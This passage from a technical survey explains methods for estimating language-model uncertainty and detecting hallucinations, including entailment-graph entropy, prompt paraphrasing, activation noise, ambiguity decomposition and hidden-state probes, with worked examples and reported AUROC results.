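4. Give each root its own probability plus that of every cluster it entails, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute their entropy.
5. Multiply the entropy by one plus the share of root pairs that contradict each other.

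If five samples say "in the 1920s" and five say "in the early 20th century", there is one root and the score is 0. If instead four samples say "in the 1920s", three say "1926" and three say "1929", the two years are the roots. Each has a weight of 0.3 plus the 0.4 from the decade, which rescales to 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69. The score then doubles to 1.39 because the years contradict each other. Semantic entropy is 1.09 for the same samples, so the logical graph raises the score when answers conflict, as well as lowering it when they differ only in how specific they are.

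The method can also hide uncertainty about a detail. If nine samples are "in the 1920s" and one is "1926", the only root is "1926" and the score is 0. That score is reasonable if the user sees the decade, but if the user sees "1926", it suggests certainty about a year that appears in only one sample in ten. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT also misses this uncertainty if the entailment model labels the other nine samples neutral, because SelfCheckGPT discards that label.

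LGU can use token probabilities or just counts, and has no settings to tune beyond those of the clustering. Dong and colleagues tested it on eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four question sets. The largest gain was for Falcon-7b-instruct on questions from Google searches, where AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.752. For Qwen3-32B, one of the newer models, it rose from 0.748 to 0.796 on the same questions and from 0.721 to 0.783 on BioASQ, but fell from 0.866 to 0.862 on TriviaQA. Dong and colleagues claim that LGU never does worse than semantic entropy, but their results include several small losses like this. Even without one-way entailments, the multiplier for contradictions can change the order of the scores.

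Gains tended to be larger where more questions produced nested answers. On average, 64% of questions did so on TriviaQA and 93% on SQuAD, a dataset built from Wikipedia passages. Kernel Language Entropy did almost as well as LGU, with an average AUROC rank of 1.63 against 1.54, where 1 is best. So graded similarity seems to capture much of the same information without explicitly representing which answer contains which.

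### Groups within groups

Suppose a user asks how a city could stay cooler in summer. The sampled answers "plant street trees", "create parks" and "cover roofs with plants" differ, but all involve adding greenery. In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) try to measure this kind of nested grouping from text alone, using structural entropy, which comes from the study of networks.

The program links every ordered pair of answers, with a weight equal to the probability of entailment plus half the probability of a neutral verdict. It then imagines a random walk that moves between answers in proportion to these weights. Next it builds a tree with single answers at the bottom and larger groups above them. Each group α in the tree contributes

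H(α) = −(g / vol) log₂(V / V_parent)

where V is the share of time the walk spends in the group, V_parent is the same share for the group one level up, g is how often the walk enters from outside, and vol is the total weight of the network. Starting from a flat tree, the program merges or combines groups as long as this lowers the total, and the final total is the score. A group that the walk rarely enters adds little, so answers that form clear groups get a low score.

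The program divides each answer's outgoing weights by their sum, which removes their overall strength. With a flat tree, the formulas therefore give ten mutually entailing answers a score of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the same as ten mutually neutral answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that a flat tree can reproduce semantic entropy, but the proof uses a specially constructed network. A sensible first test of an implementation is to run it on ten identical answers.

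For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported average AUROC over five question sets was 0.73 with SeSE and 0.63 with semantic entropy, a relative gain of 15.3%. The gains for the three other models were between 5 and 7 points.

### Clustering by embeddings

Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, keep hard clusters but form them from sentence embeddings, with no entailment model. The program merges clusters while the average cosine similarity between their members is at least 0.95. It then multiplies each cluster's share pᵢ by the average similarity of the pairs inside it:

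SINdex = −Σ p′ᵢ ln p′ᵢ, where p′ᵢ = pᵢ × average similarity within cluster i

The multiplication changes little, because the threshold keeps the average similarity at 0.95 or above. With similarities of 0.97 in the two larger clusters, the bridge example still scores 0.90. The average is undefined for a cluster with one answer, so a program needs a convention, such as setting it to 1. Looser clusters can lower the score when they are small, although the paper argues that they always raise it. For example, five clusters of two answers score 1.61 at a similarity of 1 and 1.58 at 0.96. Any advantage of SINdex must therefore come mainly from the clustering.

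Embeddings can group answers that strict entailment separates. In one example, the embedding method grouped "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" with "The answer is Saturn", while the entailment method separated them because only the first rules out Earth. The embedding method also scales better, and clustered 200 answers 60 times as fast as the entailment method.

The reported gains are large. For Llama-2-7b-chat, AUROC rose from 0.739 to 0.833 on Google searches and from 0.763 to 0.821 on TriviaQA. Abdaljalil and colleagues marked an answer correct if its embedding had a similarity above 0.95 to the reference answer's, and they used the same embedding model to cluster answers. If that model places two different names too close together, the error affects both the score and the marks. The gains are therefore weak evidence that SINdex would do better if people or a capable language model marked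 the answers.

Conflicting answers can have similar embeddings. To avoid scoring them as similar, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) takes the geometric mean of embedding similarity and mutual entailment. A pair with an embedding similarity of 0.95 and an entailment score of 0.04 gets a combined similarity of only 0.19. The method also lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

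### Weighting tokens by relevance

Uncertainty scores based on token probabilities give filler words as much weight as the words that carry the answer. Duan and colleagues proposed Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) in 2023 to correct this. To find a token's relevance, SAR deletes the token and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. It then rescales the relevances to sum to one and uses them to weight the tokens' negative log-probabilities.

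For example, the answer "It was Olsen" might have three tokens, one per word, with relevances of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, most of the uncertainty is in the first word and the weighted score is 0.09. If the first and last probabilities are swapped, most of the uncertainty is in the name and the score is 0.63. The unweighted average is 0.28 in both cases.

The full SAR method also compares samples. It raises the probability of each answer according to how similar the other samples are to it and how probable they are, so an answer that other samples support counts as less uncertain. SAR needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

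### When the extra machinery is worth having

The fairest comparison is between scores computed on the same questions and models, so the table gives the average AUROCs that Zhao and colleagues report over five question sets: BioASQ, Google searches, SQuAD, elementary math problems and TriviaQA. The SelfCheckGPT column is for the version that prompts a language model.

| Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Kernel Language Entropy | SeSE |
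|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

SeSE leads in every row, but its inventors ran the test. The result for Kernel Language Entropy is more convincing because it comes from a rival team, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the set-up. On TriviaQA, it gained between 3 and 10 points over semantic entropy in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but less than 2 points on each of the eight models that Dong and colleagues tested. Published gains are therefore a poor guide to results with another model and prompt.

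All of these scores except SAR can be computed from saved text, so it is easy to try several on a few hundred questions with known answers. Graded or logical comparison, as in Kernel Language Entropy or LGU, is likely to help if semantic entropy often puts a date and its year, or a city and its country, in separate clusters. If the clusters are instead different names that cannot both be right, discrete semantic entropy already captures the disagreement. SelfCheckGPT is the better choice when the system must judge the particular answer it is about to show.

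For ten answers, the matrix calculations take negligible time compared with sampling. Comparing the answers can take more computation in Kernel Language Entropy and SeSE than in greedy clustering, because they always compare all 90 ordered pairs, while greedy clustering compares only 18 when every answer agrees.

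## Disturbing the question or the model and watching the answer

The scores described so far are computed by asking the same model the same question repeatedly, which works poorly when the model strongly prefers a wrong answer. If that answer has a probability of 92%, ten samples will all give it about 43% of the time, and in most other sets of ten, only one or two samples will differ. Perturbation sensitivity is how much the answer changes after a slight change to the prompt or the model's activations. Measuring it can reveal a fragile answer that resampling would repeat.

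Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is older, so the answer is yes, but GPT-3 answered no with a probability of 92%. When they reworded the question in four ways, GPT-3 switched to yes for two of the rewordings (83% and 94%) and stayed with no for the other two (97% and 95%). It gave a firm answer each time, but the answer depended on the wording, which is as arbitrary as depending on the random seed.

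### Paraphrasing the prompt

SPUQ is short for sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification. In its main version, the program takes four steps:

1. Ask a language model for k paraphrases of the prompt, in a single call.
2. Put the original prompt and each paraphrase to the model under test, once each.
3. Measure how similar the answer to each paraphrase, yᵢ, is to the answer to the original, y₀.
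4. Average these similarities, giving more weight to paraphrases that are closer to the original prompt.

The result is a confidence score between 0 and 1:

c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = s(x₀, xᵢ)

Here x₀ is the original prompt, xᵢ is a paraphrase and s is a measure of text similarity. For yes-no answers, s(y₀, yᵢ) is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Two of the four answers in the Jay-Z example match the original, so with equal weights c is 0.5. Resampling the original question would give a confidence close to 1.

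Gao and colleagues also tried smaller changes to the prompt, such as extra line breaks or question marks, and different system messages (the general instructions that precede a user's question). Paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of their test cases. Raising the sampling temperature also helped, but choosing it at random did not.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar confidence. Across five models from the GPT and PaLM families and four question sets, SPUQ roughly halved this error. On ChatGPT's summaries of news articles, the error was 0.406 with plain resampling and 0.209 with SPUQ. The benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts.

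A lower calibration error does not guarantee a higher AUROC. If a model is overconfident, subtracting 0.2 from every confidence score can reduce the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Some of SPUQ's gain may come from a similar overall drop in confidence, because Gao and colleagues chose its settings to minimize calibration error on 30 development questions, and a higher temperature lowers confidence overall. However, SPUQ's confidence also correlated better with accuracy in most cases, which subtracting a constant could not achieve.

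Later work confirms that answers often depend on the prompt. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models multiple-choice questions and varied the format, for example by reordering the options. They took the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so every change in the answer came from the prompt. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored about 29% on the medical benchmark Med-HALT in every format, but its answer changed with the format on 52% of the questions. That figure includes every question on which any two formats produced different answers, so adding formats can raise it but not lower it.

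Their main example also shows that perturbation cannot distinguish a consistent error from knowledge. The question concerned a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B changed its answer, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adapts SPUQ to multiple-choice questions when a service returns a probability for each option. The uncertainty of an option is one minus its probability, either averaged over the paraphrases or taken from the paraphrase that gives the option its lowest probability. If an option's probability is 0.9 under four paraphrases and 0.3 under a fifth, the average uncertainty is 0.22 and the worst case is 0.7. The worst case exposes a fragile answer better, but a single bad paraphrase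 can make it misleading.

### Adding noise to the activations

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, disturb the model instead of the question. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose outputs, or activations, help to update the hidden state. The method adds small random numbers to these activations:

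1. For each sample, draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and a limit α.
2. Add this vector to the MLP activations in roughly the top third of the layers, at every token of the answer.
3. Pick the tokens at a temperature of 0.5, as in ordinary sampling.
4. Repeat until there are ten answers, then compute the entropy of the final answers.

Adding noise to the activations is approximately the same as changing the MLP's bias terms, which are learned parameters. Because the noise stays the same throughout an answer, the method is like asking ten slightly different models once each. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. A finite training set leaves many settings of the parameters plausible, and if the data firmly established a fact, the answer should be the same under all of them.

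Anyone reimplementing the method should check the base of the logarithm. In the paper's worked example, the answer is 3 twice and 4 once, and the entropy is given as 0.275. That is correct for base-10 logarithms, but the entropy in nats is 0.64.

This table gives the AUROC without and with noise, using the same number of samples and the same temperature:

| Model | Math problems (GSM8K) | Commonsense (CSQA) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
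|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

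The gains were 2 to 7 points on math problems and at most 2 points on trivia, the closest of the three to a test of recall. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise builds up over the steps of a worked solution, whereas a trivia answer is only a few words long. The noise also improved other scores computed from the same samples. On trivia, semantic entropy's detection score rose from 0.757 to 0.772. All six models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the gain on a current large model is unknown.

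The noise has to be strong enough to change weak answers without damaging the model. Liu and colleagues chose α from six values between 0.01 and 0.11, using validation questions for each combination of model and question set. The best value for Mistral was 0.01 on trivia and 0.07 on commonsense questions. They also tried using one rule for all three question sets, scaling the noise to the size of the activations. For Llama-3.2-3B on math problems, this rule gave a gain of 3.4 points instead of 6.2. Anyone without labeled questions of the right kind should therefore expect smaller gains than those in the table.

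The type of noise matters too. When separate noise is drawn for each layer, some of it cancels out, and the same model's AUROC on math problems fell from 0.827 to 0.802. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, lowered accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5% at a rate of only 1%, while accuracy with added noise was 70.8%.

On math problems, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved hallucination detection, while raising the temperature to 1.0 did not, so noise does more than imitate a higher temperature. Combining noise with changes to the prompt can help further. For Llama-3.2-3B on trivia, shuffling the example questions in the prompt raised AUROC from 0.774 to 0.783, noise raised it to 0.785, and both together raised it to 0.792. Noise injection adds no noticeable delay but requires access to the model's internals, while paraphrasing works with any model that returns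 text.

Ordinary samples, drawn from an unaltered prompt, remain a strong baseline. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 uncertainty scores on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The two best overall, Deg and EigV, use the similarities between such samples. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, and none was best in every setting.

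### Keeping the meaning intact

A paraphrase must preserve everything that determines the answer. Suppose a program rewords "Who designed the bridge?" as "Who built the bridge?" A model that knows both the designer and the contractor will name a different person for each wording. If half of the prompts use each wording, the entropy is 0.69 even though the model knows both answers. A paraphrase can also make the score too low by adding a hint. "Which Norwegian engineer designed the bridge?" may lead a model that was guessing to name Olsen every time.

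Researchers try to prevent such changes with instructions and checks. *GRADE* (2026) instructs its paraphrasing model to preserve the original meaning and entity names. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses 30 paraphrases of each question that vary the grammar and word choice but add no hints. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a small model to write paraphrases that cause other models to fail, and counts a failure only if a separate check finds that the paraphrase means the same as the original. Without that check, the paraphrasing model could succeed by asking a different question.

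SPUQ gives less weight to paraphrases that are far from the original, but similar wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning. Changing "before" to "after" in the Jay-Z question alters one word and reverses the correct answer. Two of the four published rewordings also change the question slightly by asking whether the event is "likely" or "possible". Without them, the confidence is still 0.5, because one of the two remaining answers matches the original.

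Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question or adding a line break is less likely than paraphrasing to alter the question, but such small changes may miss some fragile answers. A useful control is to apply the disturbance to questions the model reliably answers correctly. If many of those answers change, the noise is too strong or the paraphrases have altered the questions.

### Splitting the entropy of an ambiguous question

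An ambiguous question, such as "Who is the president of this country?", has more than one meaning that a rewording could preserve. As with the World Cup question, a well-informed model may give different answers, and a high disagreement score is then a false alarm.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, for example one for each country. The program samples ten answers to each clarified version and groups them by meaning. It then splits the entropy of the pooled answers into two parts:

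H(pooled answers) = average H within each version + disagreement between versions

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification. It measures how much knowing which clarification the model received reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average.

Suppose there are two equally likely clarifications and two possible answers, A and B. The total entropy is 0.69 in both of these cases:

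| Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Average entropy within versions | Disagreement between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | always B | 0 | 0.69 |
| A or B, equally often | A or B, equally often | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first case, the model has a firm answer to each version, so the user only needs to say which one they meant. In the second, clarifying the question does not help because the model is guessing either way. Semantic entropy computed on the pooled answers doesn't distinguish these cases.

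Hou and colleagues call the disagreement term aleatoric, because the model stays the same and only the meaning of the question varies. They treat the average entropy within versions as epistemic, because it remains after the ambiguity is removed.

The Bayesian decomposition uses the same equation but reverses the labels. Its versions are models with different plausible parameters, all given the same question. If the training data settled the fact, these models would agree, so their disagreement is epistemic: it indicates missing knowledge. The average of the models' individual entropies is aleatoric, because it remains even when the parameters are known. If the two versions in the table were two models instead of two clarifications, the first row would show epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric.

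The meaning of the disagreement term therefore depends on what the program varied. In the Jay-Z example, if we assign the probability that GPT-3 did not give to its stated answer to the opposite answer, the total entropy across the five wordings is 0.67. Of this, 0.26 is the average entropy within wordings and 0.41 is the disagreement between them. A program that treated these paraphrases as clarifications would classify the question as ambiguous, although the problem is in the model.

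This may explain why researchers classify SPUQ differently. Gao and colleagues describe paraphrasing as a way to measure epistemic uncertainty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, list SPUQ under input uncertainty, which they treat as aleatoric. The epistemic label fits paraphrases that keep the meaning, and the aleatoric label fits changes that select one of several meanings.

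SPUQ takes only one answer per wording, so it cannot separate the entropy within wordings from the disagreement between them. The entropy within each wording is always zero, and all the variation counts as disagreement. Sampling ten answers for each of five clarifications solves this but requires 50 answers. Even then, the entropy within clarifications indicates missing knowledge only if each clarified question has a single right answer.

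### Tests on ambiguous questions

Hou and colleagues tested whether their aleatoric term could identify ambiguous questions. They used GPT-3.5 and 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people marked the questions that have several readings.

| Score | AUROC for detecting ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 |
| Disagreement term, clarifications by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
| Disagreement term, clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 |

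Semantic entropy did little better than chance. The gap between the last two rows shows that the method depends heavily on finding the right clarifications. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle, and a model that does not notice a second reading cannot write a clarification for it.

The method also helped detect wrong answers. On 200 real Google searches, the total entropy over rephrased questions had an AUROC of 0.723, against 0.638 for semantic entropy. On math problems the gain was smaller, from 0.882 to 0.897.

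Models can give consistent answers even to ambiguous questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 uncertainty scores on 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. The five models almost never asked for clarification of the vague questions. They usually chose one reading and answered it consistently, so the uncertainty scores were lower for vague questions than for questions the models got wrong, and did not reveal the ambiguity.

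Questions with several acceptable answers had the opposite effect, raising the uncertainty scores of correct answers so that they looked like guesses. *MAQA* (2024) also reports that AUROC fell more on questions with several correct answers than on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA.

*Why Don't You Know?* measures performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting them in the ideal order. Averaged over the five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several correct answers, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions. All 16 scores declined similarly on average. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only scores that need no access to the model's internals, showed the same pattern.

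Ambiguity is a particular risk in medicine, where a patient may ask about a painkiller without mentioning another illness. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite clear questions from three medical collections to make them vague. They then tested how well different scores told the vague versions from the clear ones, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62, close to chance and sometimes worse. A probe trained on hidden states scored between 0.89 and 1.00, although it may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's rewriting style as well as ambiguity.

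The researchers also simulated a system that asks for clarification before it answers. Whenever the probe flagged a vague question, they replaced the question with its clear original, which raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, for example, rose from 48.6% to 59.4%. But every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have received the clear version every time. The test shows that clarification improves answers, but not whether the probe can avoid asking for it when a question is already clear.

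## Reading uncertainty from the model's internal states

Most of the scores so far compare finished answers, which show only the end of the model's computation. The hidden states that led to those answers offer another way to measure uncertainty. Papers on internal divergence can mean any of three quantities:

- how far the hidden states of several sampled answers spread apart
- how much the layers disagree while the model produces a single answer
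- how far one hidden state lies along a direction that a probe has learned to associate with uncertainty

Measuring the spread of internal states across samples requires as much sampling as semantic entropy. Methods based on layer disagreement or learned directions need at most one generated answer, but they usually depend on a trained classifier.

### Spread of hidden states across samples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, propose a score called EigenScore. The program samples K answers, usually ten, and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. It then computes

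C = ZᵀJZ, where J = I − (1/d) 11ᵀ

EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(C + αI) = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ

The columns of Z are the K hidden states, d is the number of coordinates in each, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C + αI. The constant α, set to 0.001, keeps the logarithms defined. Chen and colleagues call C a covariance matrix, but J centers each hidden state by subtracting the average of its own coordinates, not the average of the ten hidden states. Ten identical answers therefore give one large eigenvalue and nine equal to α.

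The log-determinant is large when the hidden states point in many different directions. If the states followed a Gaussian distribution, the log-determinant would equal their entropy up to constants, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a measure of uncertainty.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, replace the determinant with the effective rank. They put the hidden states side by side in a matrix, compute its singular values σᵢ and rescale these to sum to one:

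pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The result is 1 when all the hidden states point the same way. It equals the number of hidden states when they are all at right angles and equally long. For two centred hidden states of length 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Cosine similarity | EigenScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.51 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

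The EigenScore of identical answers depends mostly on α. With α = 0.0001 it would be −4.26, while the other two values would hardly change. EigenScore also depends on the length of the hidden-state vectors. Doubling both vectors in the last row raises it from 0.00 to 1.39 and leaves the effective rank at 2, so an EigenScore cut-off chosen for one model does not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of meanings, but this is a loose interpretation because two answers with the same meaning but different wording can also have an effective rank well above 1.

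Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on three older models, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. With LLaMA-7B, its AUROC was 0.804 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and 0.815 on SQuAD. Using the average word overlap between samples as the predictor gave an AUROC of only about 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, perplexity, which needs only one answer, did slightly better than EigenScore (0.836 against 0.827).

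Hidden states from layers near the middle worked much better than those from early or final layers, and the last token's hidden state worked better than an average over all tokens. Performance improved with more samples, up to about 15, and dropped sharply at temperatures above 1.

Chen and colleagues also try to expose wrong answers that a model repeats. During generation, they clip extreme activations in the model's second-to-last layer, with limits set at the top and bottom 0.2% of activation values stored from 3,000 tokens. Like adding noise to the activations, this is meant to change overconfident answers. Clipping raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points. They counted all errors together, so the result does not show how many repeated errors the method exposed.

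The effective rank was slightly better still. Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on four question sets, and the effective rank beat all five other scores in eight of the twelve combinations of model and question set. For Llama-2-7B-chat, its average AUROC was 0.764, against 0.762 for EigenScore and 0.759 for semantic entropy, and the gaps for the other two models were about as small. The researchers used word overlap to judge which answers were right, and a different rule could reverse differences this small.

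EigenScore can fail when answers are very short. Liang and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because single-letter samples produce nearly identical hidden states.

### Disagreement between layers

After its last layer, a language model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The same operation works on the hidden state of an earlier layer:

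p(ℓ) = softmax(W norm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ and W is the unembedding matrix. Researchers call this the logit lens. It gives the prediction the model would make if computation stopped at layer ℓ. The predictions from early layers can be hard to interpret, so several variants transform the hidden state first. One variant, the tuned lens, applies a learned linear map and shift, as Liang and colleagues explain in their survey.

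Suppose that after layer 20 of a 32-layer model, "Peeters" has a probability of 0.7 and "Olsen" 0.2, and by layer 32 the probabilities have swapped. A simple layer-disagreement score could count how often the top token changes, or measure the distance between the predictions of successive layers. But a late change is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the model is uncertain or that a later layer has retrieved the right name.

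*ICR Probe* (2025) uses a classifier to interpret the model's internal states. For each token of the answer, it gives every layer a score that describes how that layer updated the hidden state. It then averages each layer's scores over the tokens and feeds the averages to a small neural network. The network has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, or about 14,600 parameters in total for a 32-layer model. Its output is the probability that the answer is not a hallucination, so anyone comparing it with an uncertainty score has to reverse it. Because the scores are averaged over tokens, a single invented name in a long answer may have little effect on the output.

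Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, measure how well one layer predicts the next. They fit one set of linear models to questions that the language model answered correctly and another to questions that it got wrong. For a new question, they compare how well the two sets explain each part of a layer's update:

ln [ p(update | previous layer, right) / p(update | previous layer, wrong) ]

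A positive value means that the update looks more like those that accompany correct answers. A regression then selects and weights the most useful of these values. As a control, Dakhmouche and colleagues ran the same regression on the raw hidden states. The table gives the AUROC on about 14,000 questions from MMLU:

| Model | Probability of the chosen token | Raw hidden states | Best layer-to-layer version |
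|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

Reading the hidden states helps a great deal with Qwen3-8B and a little with the others. Modelling the change from layer to layer adds less than 0.001 for every model, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A claim that layer disagreement detects errors should therefore include a comparison with a plain probe on the same hidden states.

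### Semantic entropy probes

A linear probe multiplies one hidden state by a list of learned weights and adds up the results. This measures how far the hidden state lies along a single direction. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a probe to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, without drawing the samples. They belong to the Oxford group that developed semantic entropy. Training takes four steps:

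1. For each training question, generate one answer by greedy decoding and save a hidden state.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
3. Label the question as high or low entropy.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.

Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences. The questions need no reference answers, so any suitable unlabeled collection would do. (In the paper's formula for a cluster's share of the samples, the divisor is the number of clusters. This appears to be a slip for the number of samples.)

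To label entropies as high or low, the program chooses the cut-off that minimises the sum of squared distances between the entropies and the mean of their group. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.50 and 1.83. A cut-off between 0.33 and 1.50 gives a sum of 0.13, while one between 0 and 0.33 gives 1.24, so the program chooses the first. Splitting the questions in half worked slightly less well. The probe outputs a probability of high entropy, so it can still rank questions within each group.

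Kossen and colleagues tested probes on hidden states from two positions. At the last token of the answer, just before the marker that ends it, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Results were only slightly worse at the last token of the prompt, where a system can use the probe to decline a question before generating any of the answer.

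Later layers generally worked best for short answers, but for full sentences the best layer was more often an intermediate one. This is probably because the final layers mostly encode the next word, which may have little to do with the content of the answer. In their main comparisons, the researchers joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, which for Llama-2-7B were the last five of 32.

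A probe can also score well by recognizing the type of question. BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy. Probes for Llama-2-7B did very well on BioASQ even at early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probes were detecting the yes-no format.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. The researchers took a probe trained on questions without supporting text and tested it on TriviaQA questions, with and without passages that contained the answers. Adding the passages raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell. A control with irrelevant passages would show whether the probe was responding to the answer or just to the presence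 of a passage.

### Probes trained on correctness

A correctness probe has the same form as a semantic entropy probe, but its training labels record whether each answer was right, so someone has to grade the training answers. Kossen and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of probe detect wrong answers, using training sets of the same size.

When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, neither the semantic entropy probe nor the correctness probe was consistently better. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probe to 2.8 points in favour of the semantic entropy probe, depending on the model and answer length. When the researchers trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, the semantic entropy probe did better in all six set-ups, by 2.2 to 10.5 points, with the largest gain on Mistral-7B.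 It still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

One possible reason is that correctness depends on facts outside the model, whereas semantic entropy is a property of the model. The probes also predicted entropy more accurately than correctness, which fits this explanation. A correctness probe may also learn which topics the model tends to get wrong in one dataset, which is of little use in another.

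A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, which is low when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so even a perfect probe would miss such an error. A probe trained to predict correctness could detect it if the model's hidden state differs from those for correct answers.

Correctness probes can also outperform sampling on familiar questions. Dakhmouche and colleagues asked four models to answer TriviaQA questions and then judge their own answers, and used a probe on the resulting activations to predict correctness. The probe's AUROC was between 0.871 and 0.896, compared with 0.791 to 0.835 for semantic entropy. That comparison covers only one dataset, and Kossen and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage could shrink or disappear on unfamiliar questions. A correctness probe therefore makes most sense for a system that will keep receiving questions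 similar to those whose answers have already been marked.

### A rival that uses only token entropy

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) needs one answer and no hidden states. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute the token entropy at each position of the answer, then take the mean h̄ and the maximum h_max:

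CES = √( F(h̄) × F(h_max) )

F(z) is the share of reference-answer tokens with entropy at most z. The supervised version uses only correct answers as references. The unsupervised version uses all answers, which works when errors are too rare to distort the distribution much.

Suppose an answer has four tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, so the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.6. If 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.5 and 95% have an entropy of at most 1.6, the score is √(0.70 × 0.95) = 0.82. An answer whose four tokens all have an entropy of 0.5 has the same mean but scores 0.70. Including the maximum helps to flag an answer in which one word, such as a name, was a guess.

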